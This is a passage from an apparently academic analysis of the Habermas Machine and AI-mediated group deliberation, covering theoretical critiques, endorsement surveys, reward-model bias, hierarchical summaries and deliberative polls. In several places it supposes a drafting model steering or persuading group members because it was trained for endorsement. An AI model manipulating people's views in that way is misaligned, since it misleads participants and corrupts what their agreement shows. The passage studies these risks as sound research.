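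Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine turns consensus into a target. In Habermas's theory, people aim at agreement while they argue, and the standing of the result depends on how well they argue. The Habermas Machine selects texts directly for predicted agreement, so it could produce more agreement without better reasons behind it, much as a school could raise its exam results by teaching only what the exam tests. But Palomo Hernández goes too far when he says that the design prevents the parties from concluding that their positions are irreconcilable, because a winning text can describe a disagreement.

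He makes a similar complaint about the machine-generated questions. The designers removed any they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments, but for Habermas, people should be able to contest any topic and even the procedure itself. This is an objection to the experiments more than to the machine, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, since a group could use the same system to discuss its own questions.

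### Conflict and the habit of arguing

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe raises a more basic objection to consensus, which is that conflict is a permanent part of politics and any consensus is a temporary result of power that leaves somebody out. In her view, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for their positions but accept each other's right to do so. She calls this agonistic pluralism, from the Greek word for a contest.

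Applied to the voting-age group, Mouffe's argument counts against the successful compromise as much as the failed one. Once the group "supports votes at 16 if schools teach politics properly", Evan's opposition no longer appears, and a voter reading the text can't tell what the two sides were or which one to join. Better drafting wouldn't help, because she objects to publishing one shared position where there are two opposed ones. Her objection would apply equally if the five had written the statement together after a month of discussion, so someone can accept Habermas's case for discussion without accepting her case against settling on a shared position.

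Palomo Hernández thinks the two theorists are closer than they seem, since Habermas also wanted the results of deliberation to stay open to challenge. He adds that parties, unions and other organisations usually carry disagreements from small groups into wider politics, and that the Habermas Machine has no role for them. Once five strangers log off after an hour, nobody is left to campaign for or against the text they produced.

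Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, offers a different reason for people to do their own arguing. Tang (2026) borrows a distinction between complementary and competitive tools from David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. After people stop using a complementary tool, the ability it supported is at least as strong as before, whereas a competitive tool weakens the ability it replaces. Tang gives the example of people who send robots to the gym to lift weights for them. The robots perform impressively, but their owners lose muscle and make no friends.

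If deliberation is exercise in this sense, a system can produce an excellent statement and still leave the group worse at resolving its next disagreement. The objection applies most directly to AI delegates that deliberate for people. Members using the Habermas Machine still have to put a position into words and criticize a draft, but they get no practice at answering an opponent or conceding a point. Nobody has shown that the machine weakens these abilities, and one-hour sessions couldn't show it. To find out, researchers could compare how well regular users and non-users handle an unassisted discussion some months later.

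### Replies from developers and defenders of extrapolation

The developers accept some of this. Palomo Hernández himself quotes their remark that "even after deliberation, a plurality of views may persist." They allow a statement to record settled disagreement, and they want the machine to be one part of a larger process, which could include the face-to-face discussion that the critics say is missing. The statement would then give people something to argue about. Using it this way answers the exchange argument if organisers do arrange the discussion, but it also gives up any claim that the statement could replace that discussion.

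Tessler and colleagues also reply that the critics compare the machine with an ideal that no large public can meet. Broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality tend to trade off against one another. A conversation among millions is impossible, and confident speakers can dominate a small one. Revel and Pénigaud agree that written contributions avoid capture by the most involved participants, and add that members of an assembly may come to share a view through conformity. These are good reasons to use private writing for some purposes, but they don't show that it provides what conversation does. A public that needs the benefits of both may have to use both.

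Defenders of extrapolation can accept much of the indeterminacy argument and still hold that some claims about a group's will are settled. They can count a claim as settled if every reasonable procedure supports it. Among the seven voters, the choice between A and B is unsettled because the two rules disagree. But C loses under both rules, and six of the seven prefer B to C, so it is fair to say that the group does not want C. If all seven ranked the same statement first after reflection, any rule that respects unanimity would choose it. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar limit, since Yudkowsky wanted the machine to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere.

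This reply is sound, but it helps least on divisive questions, where people most want a mediator. It also requires some indication of whether the winning text would have won under other voting rules, which the Habermas Machine doesn't provide. Researchers could check this by recounting the published rankings with the Borda count and other methods. If the winner rarely changed, indeterminacy from the voting rule would be a minor problem in groups of five. A recount would not show whether different drafts or a differently worded question would have changed the result.

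### If a machine could predict reflective agreement perfectly

If a machine could read five short paragraphs and predict without error what their writers would think after months of evidence and discussion, it would predict on some questions that all five would agree for the same reasons. The indeterminacy argument would have little force on those questions, because the writers would not disagree about the premises or have conflicting rankings that different rules could combine into different results. On other questions the machine would predict lasting disagreement, and the argument would still apply.

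On some questions, the members would also reach different conclusions depending on how the discussion went. If Dina would come to support letting 16-year-olds vote after a secret ballot but not after an open one, a perfect predictor would produce two forecasts, and somebody would have to choose between them. The indeterminacy argument therefore fails only where every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same result.

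The strength of the exchange argument depends on why exchanging reasons matters. If it matters because it leads people to better conclusions, the forecast already contains those conclusions and the conversation is unnecessary. The discourse principle seems to allow this, since it concerns what people could agree to, not what they have agreed to. But Habermas held that justifying a norm takes an actual discussion, which no individual can carry out in thought on everyone else's behalf.

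The version of the argument that holds up concerns what members owe one another. People who take part in a discussion can object and hear an answer, and they make commitments that the others can hold them to. A forecast provides none of this. If Dina learns that she would eventually have supported votes at 16, she can still ask why, and she hasn't agreed until somebody gives her reasons that she accepts. A developer could treat the forecast as excellent evidence of what the five would accept, but it wouldn't entitle a government to tell Dina that she had already consented.

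## What people are approving when they endorse a statement

When Dina marks "somewhat agree" beside a group statement, she approves of something, but her rating doesn't show what. Suppose the statement is "We support votes at 16 once schools teach politics properly." She might have any of four reasons for agreeing:

- She believes it. If the decision were hers alone, she would lower the voting age on that condition.
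- She would still prefer to keep the voting age at 18, but she thinks the condition is a fair compromise with the people who want to lower it.
- She recognises the statement as an accurate summary of where the five of them have ended up.
- She likes the writing, which is clearer than what she managed in five minutes.

Most real ratings probably mix these. Tessler and colleagues tried to measure belief by asking whether members "personally" agreed, but that question is ambiguous when a statement is about "we". All five members of a group could honestly agree with "Three of us want votes at 16 and two of us don't" and still be as divided as before on the voting age.

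The three views of an endorsed statement depend on different reasons for endorsing it. A statement can approximate reflective agreement only if members believe it or are coming to believe it. If they accept it as a compromise, their endorsement would support the weaker claim that, after more thought, they would still accept its terms as a way of living with their disagreement.

The least-objectionable view requires only that members believe the statement or accept it as a compromise, since in either case they have no objection strong enough to reject the policy. If members endorse a statement because they like the prose, that would undermine even this view, because their endorsements wouldn't show which policies they would tolerate.

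People who doubt that a group has a single will care most about whether a statement represents the group's members accurately. Members have to recognise themselves in what Revel and Pénigaud call a reasonable representation, but they don't have to believe everything in it. Evidence that members believed the text wouldn't refute that doubt, since they might have believed a different text just as readily.

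### Settled disagreement

The developers doubt that people who rate a statement highly always believe it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their own view. They call this a form of "settled disagreement" and, in their 2026 paper, connect it with meta-consensus, a term from deliberative theory for accepting an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing on its content. Evan could endorse votes at 16 for this reason, much as a losing candidate concedes an election.

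This possibility matters to a developer who wants to use the statement as a source of values for a model. If Evan believes the statement, a model that argues for votes at 16 represents him. If he has only conceded, he might want the model to respect the group's decision and still explain his side when someone asks. His rating could be the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which way to train the model.

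Surveys after the sessions somewhat support the idea that members were judging the process. According to the 2026 paper, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and frequently said they liked the process. But people who had come to believe the statement would probably say the same.

Two other findings are more informative. The first is that members who endorsed the final statement more strongly also tended to hold positions that had come to depend more on the rest of the group. Whichever caused the other, someone who endorsed the statement only as a concession would have no reason to change their own position, so at least some of the endorsement seems to express belief.

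Members whose opinions Bakker and colleagues left out of the drafting model's input, without telling them, agreed less with the statements but rated their quality about the same. If clear prose were the only reason people agreed, these members would have agreed just as much, so the experiment is evidence against that explanation. It can't separate the other three reasons, because if the model wasn't given Evan's paragraph, he is less likely to believe the statement, to think it a fair compromise, or to find his opinion in it.

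### Machine statements against human ones

Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group to mediate. For each of four questions, the group saw one statement from its mediator and one from the machine. The mediators were not professionals, but the researchers trained them to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each one the group liked best. The bonuses could add up to about half of their base pay.

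Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The experiment had no critique round, so it compared first drafts. A professional mediator would usually take a proposal back to the parties and revise it, and nobody has tested the machine against a statement revised that way.

People could prefer one text to another for any of the four reasons, but the separate ratings for agreement and quality help a little to distinguish them. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for the machine's statements on agreement and 1.54 times as great on quality. We would expect a larger advantage on quality if people preferred the machine's statements partly because they were well written. But the two estimates are close, and the difference may be due to chance.

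Length might also explain why members agreed more with the machine's statements. These averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, even though the researchers had used several pilot tests to find ways to get people to write more. Longer statements did better on rankings, agreement and quality. When Tessler and colleagues controlled for length, members still agreed more with the machine's statements.

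That control leaves other features of the writing unchanged. A language model writes fluent, well-organised paragraphs that leave little unresolved, which may make a position easier to agree with. To test this, researchers could have a model rewrite each mediator's statement in the machine's usual style without changing its content. The machine's lead would disappear if members had been responding to the prose, and remain if its positions suited them better.

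The outside raters provide some evidence about accuracy and style. Five of them judged each statement on nine qualities.

| Quality | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine higher |
| Illogical | Machine lower |
| Captures the majority's perspective | Machine higher |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | Machine lower |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference |
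| Includes the minority's view | No significant difference |
| Polarizing | No significant difference |

According to the one-page summary of the 2024 paper, outside judges rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness". The detailed results support this only in a narrow sense. Raters were less likely to think the machine's statements expressed the writer's personal opinion, which is a kind of impartiality. But an impartial writer can still summarise a discussion badly, and there was no significant difference in how fairly raters thought the statements summarised the discussion.

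So the machine's lead over the mediators probably didn't come from more accurate summaries, unless members noticed something that outsiders missed. They may have, since Evan knows better than a stranger whether a clause says what he meant. For this reason, Bakker and colleagues criticised earlier research on summarising opinions for relying on third parties and never going back to the people whose opinions it summarised.

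The comparison also explains only the difference between two sets of statements. Members may have agreed with both texts mainly because they believed them, and preferred the machine's version because it was better written. The quality of the writing would then account for most of the 56-to-44 result but very little of the overall level of endorsement.

### Why members preferred the revised statements

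In the three main cohorts, members chose the winning revision over the winning first draft 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The preference remained significant after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. But as with the rankings, members who rejected both texts still had to choose one.

Members might also have preferred the revision because they had worked for it. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills reported in 1959 that people who had to go through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more, an effect psychologists call effort justification. Members of the voting-age group write critiques before they see the revised statements, so they may value the revisions more regardless of their content. They also see the revisions last, which might affect their preference too.

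In the critique-exclusion experiment, only one version of the machine read the critiques. Every member wrote critiques before seeing either kind of statement, so effort and order can't explain why members ranked the statements written with the critiques higher. The result also held when the researchers controlled for length.

Effort and order may still explain part of the preference in the main cohorts. If the estimate of 0.34 from the critique-exclusion experiment is in log odds, it corresponds to a preference of about 58%, compared with 66% in the main cohorts. This comparison is rough because the two experiments asked for somewhat different judgements, but effort or order could have added several percentage points.

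The experiment also doesn't show why the critiques helped. Suppose Dina writes that 16-year-olds know too little about politics, and the next draft makes lowering the voting age conditional on a course in schools. She may prefer the new draft because the policy is closer to what she believes, or simply because she can see that her point was included, which would make the text a more accurate summary and make the process seem fairer.

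Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third version that mentions every critique but leaves the policy unchanged. If members liked that version as much as the full revision, they were mainly responding to having their critiques acknowledged. A fourth version could use critiques from a different group discussing the same question. If members also liked that version, they would be approving concessions that sound reasonable to almost anyone, whether or not a member had asked for them.

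### The end-of-round survey

The most puzzling evidence comes from asking members after each round whether their view had changed and which text best expressed their current perspective.

| Answer | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| My view did not change | 60.3% |
| My view moved closer to the group opinion | 30.1% |
| My view moved in some other way | 4.6% |
| The final group opinion best expresses my perspective | 66.6% |
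| My own original opinion best expresses my perspective | 33.3% |

Twice as many people chose the group's text as chose the paragraph they had written themselves, even though most reported that their opinion had not changed. The shares for "did not change" and "final group opinion" add up to 126.9%, so the two answers must have occurred together in at least 26.9% of cases. This means that at least 45% of the people who reported no change preferred the group's words to their own, and the true figure could be much higher.

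Tessler and colleagues say these answers are consistent with their finding that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift their perspective. The 30.1% who said they had moved towards the group fit that account. It does not explain why people who reported no change still chose the group's text, a choice that could have had several reasons.

The simplest explanation is that the group statement was better written. A member's opinion was a short first draft, while the group statement was longer and had been through a round of critique. In the earlier study by Bakker and colleagues, more than 65% of the time participants preferred the best model's statements to the best human-written opinions. That is close to 66.6%, although the question was different.

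Approval that comes from better writing isn't necessarily superficial. Beth might read "once schools teach politics properly" and realise that this was what she had meant. She would then be right to report no change and to choose the group's text. A defender of the reflective view could say that she now understands her position better, which is part of what reflection should achieve.

Members may also have had different ideas of what counts as a change. Carl supported votes at 16 before the session and still does, but he has accepted a condition about schools that he had never considered. If he takes "view" to mean which side he is on, he will report no change even though his beliefs have changed. If the group's text is loosely worded, members could give the same pair of answers without changing their beliefs at all, because they can read their original positions into it.

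Evan might also still believe what he wrote at the start, but choose the group statement because he takes his "current perspective" to mean what he is now willing to go along with.

Finally, the answer options may have influenced people. "Final group opinion" sounds like the result of a discussion that replaced each member's "own original opinion". Members had also just spent fifteen minutes helping to produce the group statement and may have wanted the effort to have succeeded. The two shares add up to almost 100%, which suggests that few people, if any, could say that both texts expressed their perspective equally well. Still, a third of the answers favoured the member's own opinion, so any pressure from the wording was far from overwhelming.

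Some of this can be checked with existing data. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party guide to the published data, lists separate files for the survey responses, the final preference rankings and the ratings of the one-line positions. If the files identify members consistently, researchers could find everyone who reported no change but chose the group statement, and see which side they started on. Members of the majority may have chosen it because it expressed their existing view better. Members of the minority whose position ratings also stayed the same would be more likely to have accepted a statement they didn't believe.

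### Questions that would separate the reasons

A better survey would ask about each reason separately. The table gives possible questions, with answers from two imagined members who would both mark "somewhat agree" on the current scale. Beth has come to believe the statement, and Evan has only accepted the result.

| Question | Reason tested | Beth | Evan |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you were deciding alone, would you choose this policy? | Belief | Yes | No |
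| Would you accept this policy as a fair settlement, even if it isn't your first choice? | Compromise | Yes | Yes |
| Does the statement accurately report what members of your group think? | Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving aside whether you agree, is the statement clearly written? | Prose | Yes | Yes |

Only the first question separates them, and it is the question the reflective view depends on most. It doesn't use the word "we" or mention the group's approval, so Evan has no reason to answer on the group's behalf.

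The question of which text best expresses a member's view needs a fairer comparison. A language model could first rewrite each member's original opinion to match the group statement in length and style, and the member could confirm that the meaning was unchanged. Members would then choose between their rewritten opinion, the group statement and "both equally well". If many fewer than two-thirds chose the group statement, better writing and the lack of a neutral answer would account for much of the original result.

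The question about change could also be split into three, with members saying whether they had changed sides, whether they had added or dropped a condition, and whether their reasons had changed. Carl would answer no to the first and yes to the second, so his acceptance of the condition about schools would no longer count as "no change".

Large studies can include separate questions of this kind. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a dataset in which 4,500 people in the US each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated a model's summary of other people's opinions. They separately scored it from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their own opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how suitable it was as a basis for policy decisions.

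Those questions cover accuracy and parts of style, but none measures what the raters believe. A summary that reports both sides of the voting-age debate could be very suitable for policymakers while recommending nothing that a rater could agree or disagree with. The raters had also contributed nothing to the summaries, so they couldn't judge whether a model had misrepresented them.

It would be cheaper to have a language model predict the answers, but the predictions may be unreliable. In the same study, general-purpose models rated the summaries using the same instructions, and their scores never correlated with people's above 0.4 on any of the four qualities. A small model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did better, averaging about 0.48. That may be good enough to compare drafting systems, but too weak to show why a particular member approved a particular text.

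Separate scales have their own weakness, because people who like a text tend to score it highly on all of them. Asking about individual clauses may reduce this tendency. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that endorsement alone is an inadequate measure of deliberation and proposes letting participants flag any clause that misrepresents what they contributed. Each person could normally make up to three challenges per round, and people whose viewpoint was underrepresented could make more. The system would also show which contributions probably led to a clause, partly by removing a contribution and regenerating the text to see what changed.

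The proposal still needs testing with real groups, and it deals mainly with accuracy. It would be easy to add a second kind of flag for clauses that a member would vote against. Evan might then leave "some of us think 16-year-olds know too little about politics" unmarked, and flag "we support votes at 16" as something he would vote against but not as a misrepresentation of the group.

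## How far the drafting model decides the result

The software shapes the result before any member reads a draft, because it produces some drafts and not others and predicts which of them each member would like. Evan can flag a clause he would vote against, but not a better draft that the model never wrote. The software may also shape the result afterwards, if its wording changes members' minds. To the extent that a statement's content comes from the drafting model, it reflects neither what the five agree on now nor what they would agree on after reflection.

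### Drafts that never appear

Suppose the voting-age group would prefer one compromise to every other text: votes at 16 in local elections only. If the drafting model writes that compromise with probability $p$ each time, and the drafts are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ drafts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With the usual 64 drafts, a compromise that the model writes 5% of the time appears in 96% of rounds, but one that it writes 1% of the time appears in only 47%. In the other 53%, the group can't choose the text it would like best, and nobody learns that it was missing. How often a model writes the compromise depends on its training as well as on the five paragraphs, so a different model might offer it routinely or never.

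Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe a fair set of drafts as one that mirrors the group's balance of opinion on average, while individual drafts lean towards different sides and try different framings. With two of the five members in favour of keeping the voting age at 18, about six of every sixteen drafts would lean that way. The researchers suggest checking this with the position axis, the yes-to-no scale on which they placed each text. But the axis measures only how far a text leans each way, so a set of drafts could pass this check and still omit the compromise on local elections.

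Researchers could measure the drafting model's influence directly by giving the same paragraphs to several models, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed, and comparing the winning texts. If the texts recommended the same policy, the choice of model would matter little.

### Errors in the predicted ballots

One wrong prediction can change the result in a group of five. Suppose Carl and two other members want votes at 16, and the remaining two want 18. If the reward model wrongly predicts that Carl sides with those two, a draft in favour of 18 wins the simulated election by 3 to 2. The software runs that election four times with fresh drafts but uses the same reward model and the same paragraph from Carl, so the mistake may recur each time. The members could then face four versions of a policy that most of them oppose. Carl can object in his critique, but the same reward model will predict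 his ranking of the revisions.

Errors that depend on how people write would affect some people more than others even over many rounds, whereas random errors would affect everyone alike. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models handle African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language. They also frequently gave those texts lower scores, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language.

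Newer models still have this problem. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used pairs of texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard English. On a model-based measure of similarity in meaning, tweets and their standard-English rewrites averaged 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. Yet every family of language models in the study, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less well about problems written in African American English. Reward models scored isolated dialect words higher than standard ones but penalised the dialect in some full passages, depending on the task and the model. Yang found differences at every stage from pre-training onwards, so replacing one component is unlikely to remove them.

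Neither study tested the Habermas Machine or British dialects. A typical reward model scores the dialect text itself, whereas the Habermas Machine's reward model scores drafts that are all in polished English, so the risk is that it misjudges the member's own paragraph. Yang's results on reasoning are therefore more relevant here than the scores for dialect passages.

Age is another possible source of error, because people over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample. Tessler and colleagues say the machine performed equally well for a demographically representative sample, but they call for separate evaluations of subgroups. An average over 200 people could easily look good even if the predictions for a dozen of them were poor.

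The researchers also suggest replacing each member's single predicted ranking with a range of possible rankings, weighted by likelihood. This would help when the model's prediction for Carl is uncertain, but it would do little when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong ranking. The researchers accept that no method of counting votes fully corrects a bias in the predictions.

### The two tests for slant

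Even with accurate ballots, a slanted text might pull members towards it. Tessler and colleagues tested for this twice, using the position axis.

In the main experiments, groups that saw a larger share of statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further towards the majority (b = 0.058, standard error 0.07, P = 0.37). In the virtual citizens' assembly, the researchers repeated the test for the "agree" side of each question to see whether slanted drafts explained why separate groups had moved in the same direction. They again found no significant link (b = 0.11, standard error 0.07, P = 0.152).

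These results count against the simplest worry, that members move in whichever direction the text leans. But both estimates are positive, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.08 to 0.20 and −0.03 to 0.25. If the second coefficient is in plain proportions, and 80% of the statements on asylum fell on the "agree" side instead of an even 50%, the slant would have moved about 3% of members, or up to 7 or 8% at the top of the interval. Support for easier asylum rose by 12 points, so a slant of that size probably can't explain the whole shift, though it could explain a good part of it.

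The tests would also miss a slant that every group shared, because they check whether differences in slant are linked to differences in movement. If all the drafts on asylum made the same persuasive argument, all the groups might move the same way, leaving no difference to detect. The groups in the assembly did shift together on some questions.

The axis leaves out much of what persuades people, such as whether a draft opens with the taxes that 16-year-olds pay. It is also a noisy measure of position, and random error in measuring slant tends to push the estimated effect of slant towards zero.

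Measures of agreement can also miss steering. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people in live groups of three, who had five minutes at a time to discuss how to divide money among charities. The real budget was $7,200. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory. A facilitator in a live chat also has more chances to influence people than a model that drafts a text.

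The participants' reactions are harder to dismiss. They preferred the facilitated discussions, mainly because these felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where facilitators influenced the result. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups often said they liked the process and felt they had influenced the outcome, but Parisi and colleagues give reason to doubt that such feelings would reveal steering.

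### How persuasive a short statement can be

Language models can change people's political opinions when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The models moved opinion about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. They also moved it 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

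The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much they write. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. A model restricted to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones.

A group statement averages about 126 words and makes few claims, and a reader who objects gets no reply, so the full 14 points would be a poor guide to its effect. But the restricted model was still as persuasive as debaters who moved opinion by almost 10 points, and it wrote only about 350 words per conversation. A member of a Habermas Machine group reads about 1,000 words across eight statements, though much of that is repetition. A stronger reason to expect a smaller effect is that nobody told the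 drafting model to argue for a side.

Training for endorsement could nevertheless reward persuasion. Members rank the drafts after reading them, so Dina would rank a draft highly whether it changed her mind or fit what she already thought. A reward model trained on those rankings can't distinguish the two cases. Chinchilla may have had little ability to earn higher rankings by persuading members, but a current model that wrote longer statements might have more.

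Persuasion of this kind would be weak evidence of what a group would agree to on reflection. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a draft wins endorsement in the same way, members may be endorsing a view that they did not hold before the session and will mostly have given up within a year.

### Summaries of a thousand opinions

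The experiments with the Habermas Machine used groups of about five, but Tessler and colleagues note that a newer model could process a thousand opinions at once. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the concern that training a personal reward model for each participant would take too much computing. This seems to misdescribe the system, which uses one reward model for everyone and gives it each member's paragraph as input. A thousand members and sixteen drafts would therefore require 16,000 scores but no extra training.

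Checking the result is harder. At the experiments' average of 65 words, a thousand opinions come to 65,000 words, which take more than four hours to read. Members of a group of five can notice when a statement leaves out their point, but in a group of a thousand, each can check only their own. Nobody can easily tell whether "many residents worry about cost" describes 400 people, 40 or none. Optimising for approval may make this worse, because it favours bland text in large groups, which leaves readers little to check.

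Summaries of many opinions may represent minorities less well than other people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models as summarisers. Quality improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. In summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs, people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them were represented less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.02 on a question about how AI changes life.

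The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the summaries represented these less well too. Randomly chosen sets of opinions showed almost no gap. The people with unusual opinions barely overlapped with those who felt outnumbered, so protecting the second group would not protect the first. However, the scores came from a model that only moderately matches human ratings, so some of the gap may be the model's error.

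### A hundred tables of ten

To make large deliberations easier to check, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The tables would be grouped into ten clusters of ten. The machine would look for agreement among the tables in each cluster, then among the clusters. At every stage, someone could check each text against just ten inputs.

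Suppose the residents are discussing public transport, and 60 of them want wheelchair-accessible vehicles on every route. With random seating, about 54 tables would have none of these residents, 35 would have one, 10 would have two, and one or two would have three or more. They would almost never be a majority at a table, so their demand would be kept only if the others at the table conceded it.

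Whether a demand reaches the final text depends heavily on how many of the ten inputs must contain it before the next text keeps it. The table assumes the same threshold at every stage.

| Inputs needed out of ten | Tables that keep the demand | Clusters that keep it | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 of 100 | all 10 | Keeps it |
| 2 | 12 of 100 | 3 or 4 of 10 | Probably keeps it |
| 3 | 1 or 2 of 100 | almost certainly none | Loses it |

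A real drafting model's tendency to keep or drop minor points would have the same effect as a fixed threshold. A small change in that tendency could determine whether the statement mentions the 60 residents at all.

At the tables, most supporters of a minority demand lose the chance to find an ally. The clusters then work from the tables' statements instead of people's opinions, so if a table dropped the demand, its supporters there no longer count. Unless the software passes on vote totals, a demand that two people made also looks the same as one that all ten made. If somebody prefers a slightly looser phrase in each of the three rounds, "wheelchair-accessible vehicles on every route" may end up as "inclusive transport". Each step could still summarise its ten inputs fairly, and then a checker would find no single error.

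Seating also affects the result. If the same 60 people filled six tables in one cluster, they would control that cluster's statement. If a majority decides at each stage, 216 residents could determine the final text against the other 784 by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes that practically impossible, but it also spreads small minorities thinly. Organisers could instead carry every table's dissenting points forward alongside its statement, though this would make the inputs longer. Tessler and colleagues say the method still needs testing in real settings.

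### Letting members inspect and correct the text

Members could correct some errors if they could see how the software had represented them. They could hardly check a full predicted ballot, because 64 drafts of 126 words each come to about 8,000 words. But the software could show Carl the drafts it predicts he will like most and least, and he could say whether that order is right.

Zaghouani's method of tracing clauses to contributions would also let members look up what their own paragraph had influenced. Each clause would need at least one source with a confidence above 0.5. No member suggested the condition that schools teach politics first, so it should fail that test, and the group could then decide whether to adopt it knowingly. But the software might wrongly attribute the condition to Dina, because her paragraph mentions 16-year-olds' knowledge of politics. Regenerating the clause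 without her paragraph could expose that mistake.

In Zaghouani's worked example, 12 of 200 people in a consultation on transport want better disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design", and one of the 12 objects that it omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software offers three new wordings, she picks one, and the change is recorded. The proposal gives such a group less power to block a text, because participants can force a reconsideration only with support from, for example, 20% of those active, which would be 40 people here.

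A record of sources would also help organisers investigate manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, finds that the way participants write their contributions can redirect a consensus text. But tracing sources weakens the anonymity that helps members to be candid in caucus mediation. Zaghouani recommends letting participants choose how visible their contributions are and deleting unneeded data afterwards. In a group of five, the others may be able to guess who wrote a paragraph even if the link to its source is anonymous.

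## Whether more reflection would change the agreed text

Letting members correct a draft helps it match their current views. Evidence, time and discussion might change those views, and members may then no longer agree with the text they endorsed. Deliberative polls provide the best evidence of how far opinions move under those conditions, although participants judge other people's proposals rather than agreeing on a text of their own.

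### How far opinions move

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event, which followed the usual format of briefings, small-group discussion and questions to experts. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without briefings or discussions.

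On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans started far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Over the weekend, the deliberators' policy views and their feelings about the other party became much less polarised. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence people's views, deliberative polls can reduce polarisation on complex policy matters but not on purely symbolic issues tied to identity.

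A later poll in the same series tested whether such changes last. More than 500 people deliberated online about voting and elections for a weekend or its equivalent. The organisers questioned them again about three months later, along with a control group. The figures below come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study. The last column gives the share of the weekend's change that remained.

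| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Change that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls and the count | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan professionals | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |
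| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |

The two largest shifts shrank by about half within three months, while two of the smaller ones lasted in full. All five differed significantly from the control group's change over the same period. But every policy change in the organisers' report passed that test, so the report may leave out proposals on which opinions returned to where they started.

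In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that about a year after the Dallas deliberation, participants' voting intentions and actual voting differed significantly from the control group's. They attribute the difference to increased political engagement. People can become more engaged without keeping the opinions they left Dallas with, so the finding doesn't show that those opinions lasted.

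Researchers disagree about which part of deliberation changes people's minds. Fishkin and Siu's team cites two studies in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. But in Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's research on citizens' juries, jurors' attitudes shifted more while they were gathering information and thinking by themselves than during the formal discussions. A study of whether reflection changes a group's text should therefore include both a period of information and private thought and a formal discussion, and measure opinions between the two.

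Even a modest shift in public opinion could change the texts of many small groups. In the London poll described earlier, support for votes at 16 rose from 40% to 51%. If people with those views had been split into random groups of five, about 32% of the groups would have had a majority for votes at 16 before the weekend and about 52% after it, so at least a fifth would have gained one.

### Guided reflection before a discussion

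In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested seven minutes of AI-guided self-reflection as an alternative to an expensive weekend with expert panels. The team includes Manon Revel, who has written with Pénigaud about the collective will, and Michiel Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine.

They recruited 1,465 people in the US, of whom 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each person read a neutral introduction to one policy and rated their support for it. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, and letting police use live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, participants did one of three things:

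- talk to a chatbot that asked them about their views
- answer similar questions in writing, without help
- watch an unrelated video

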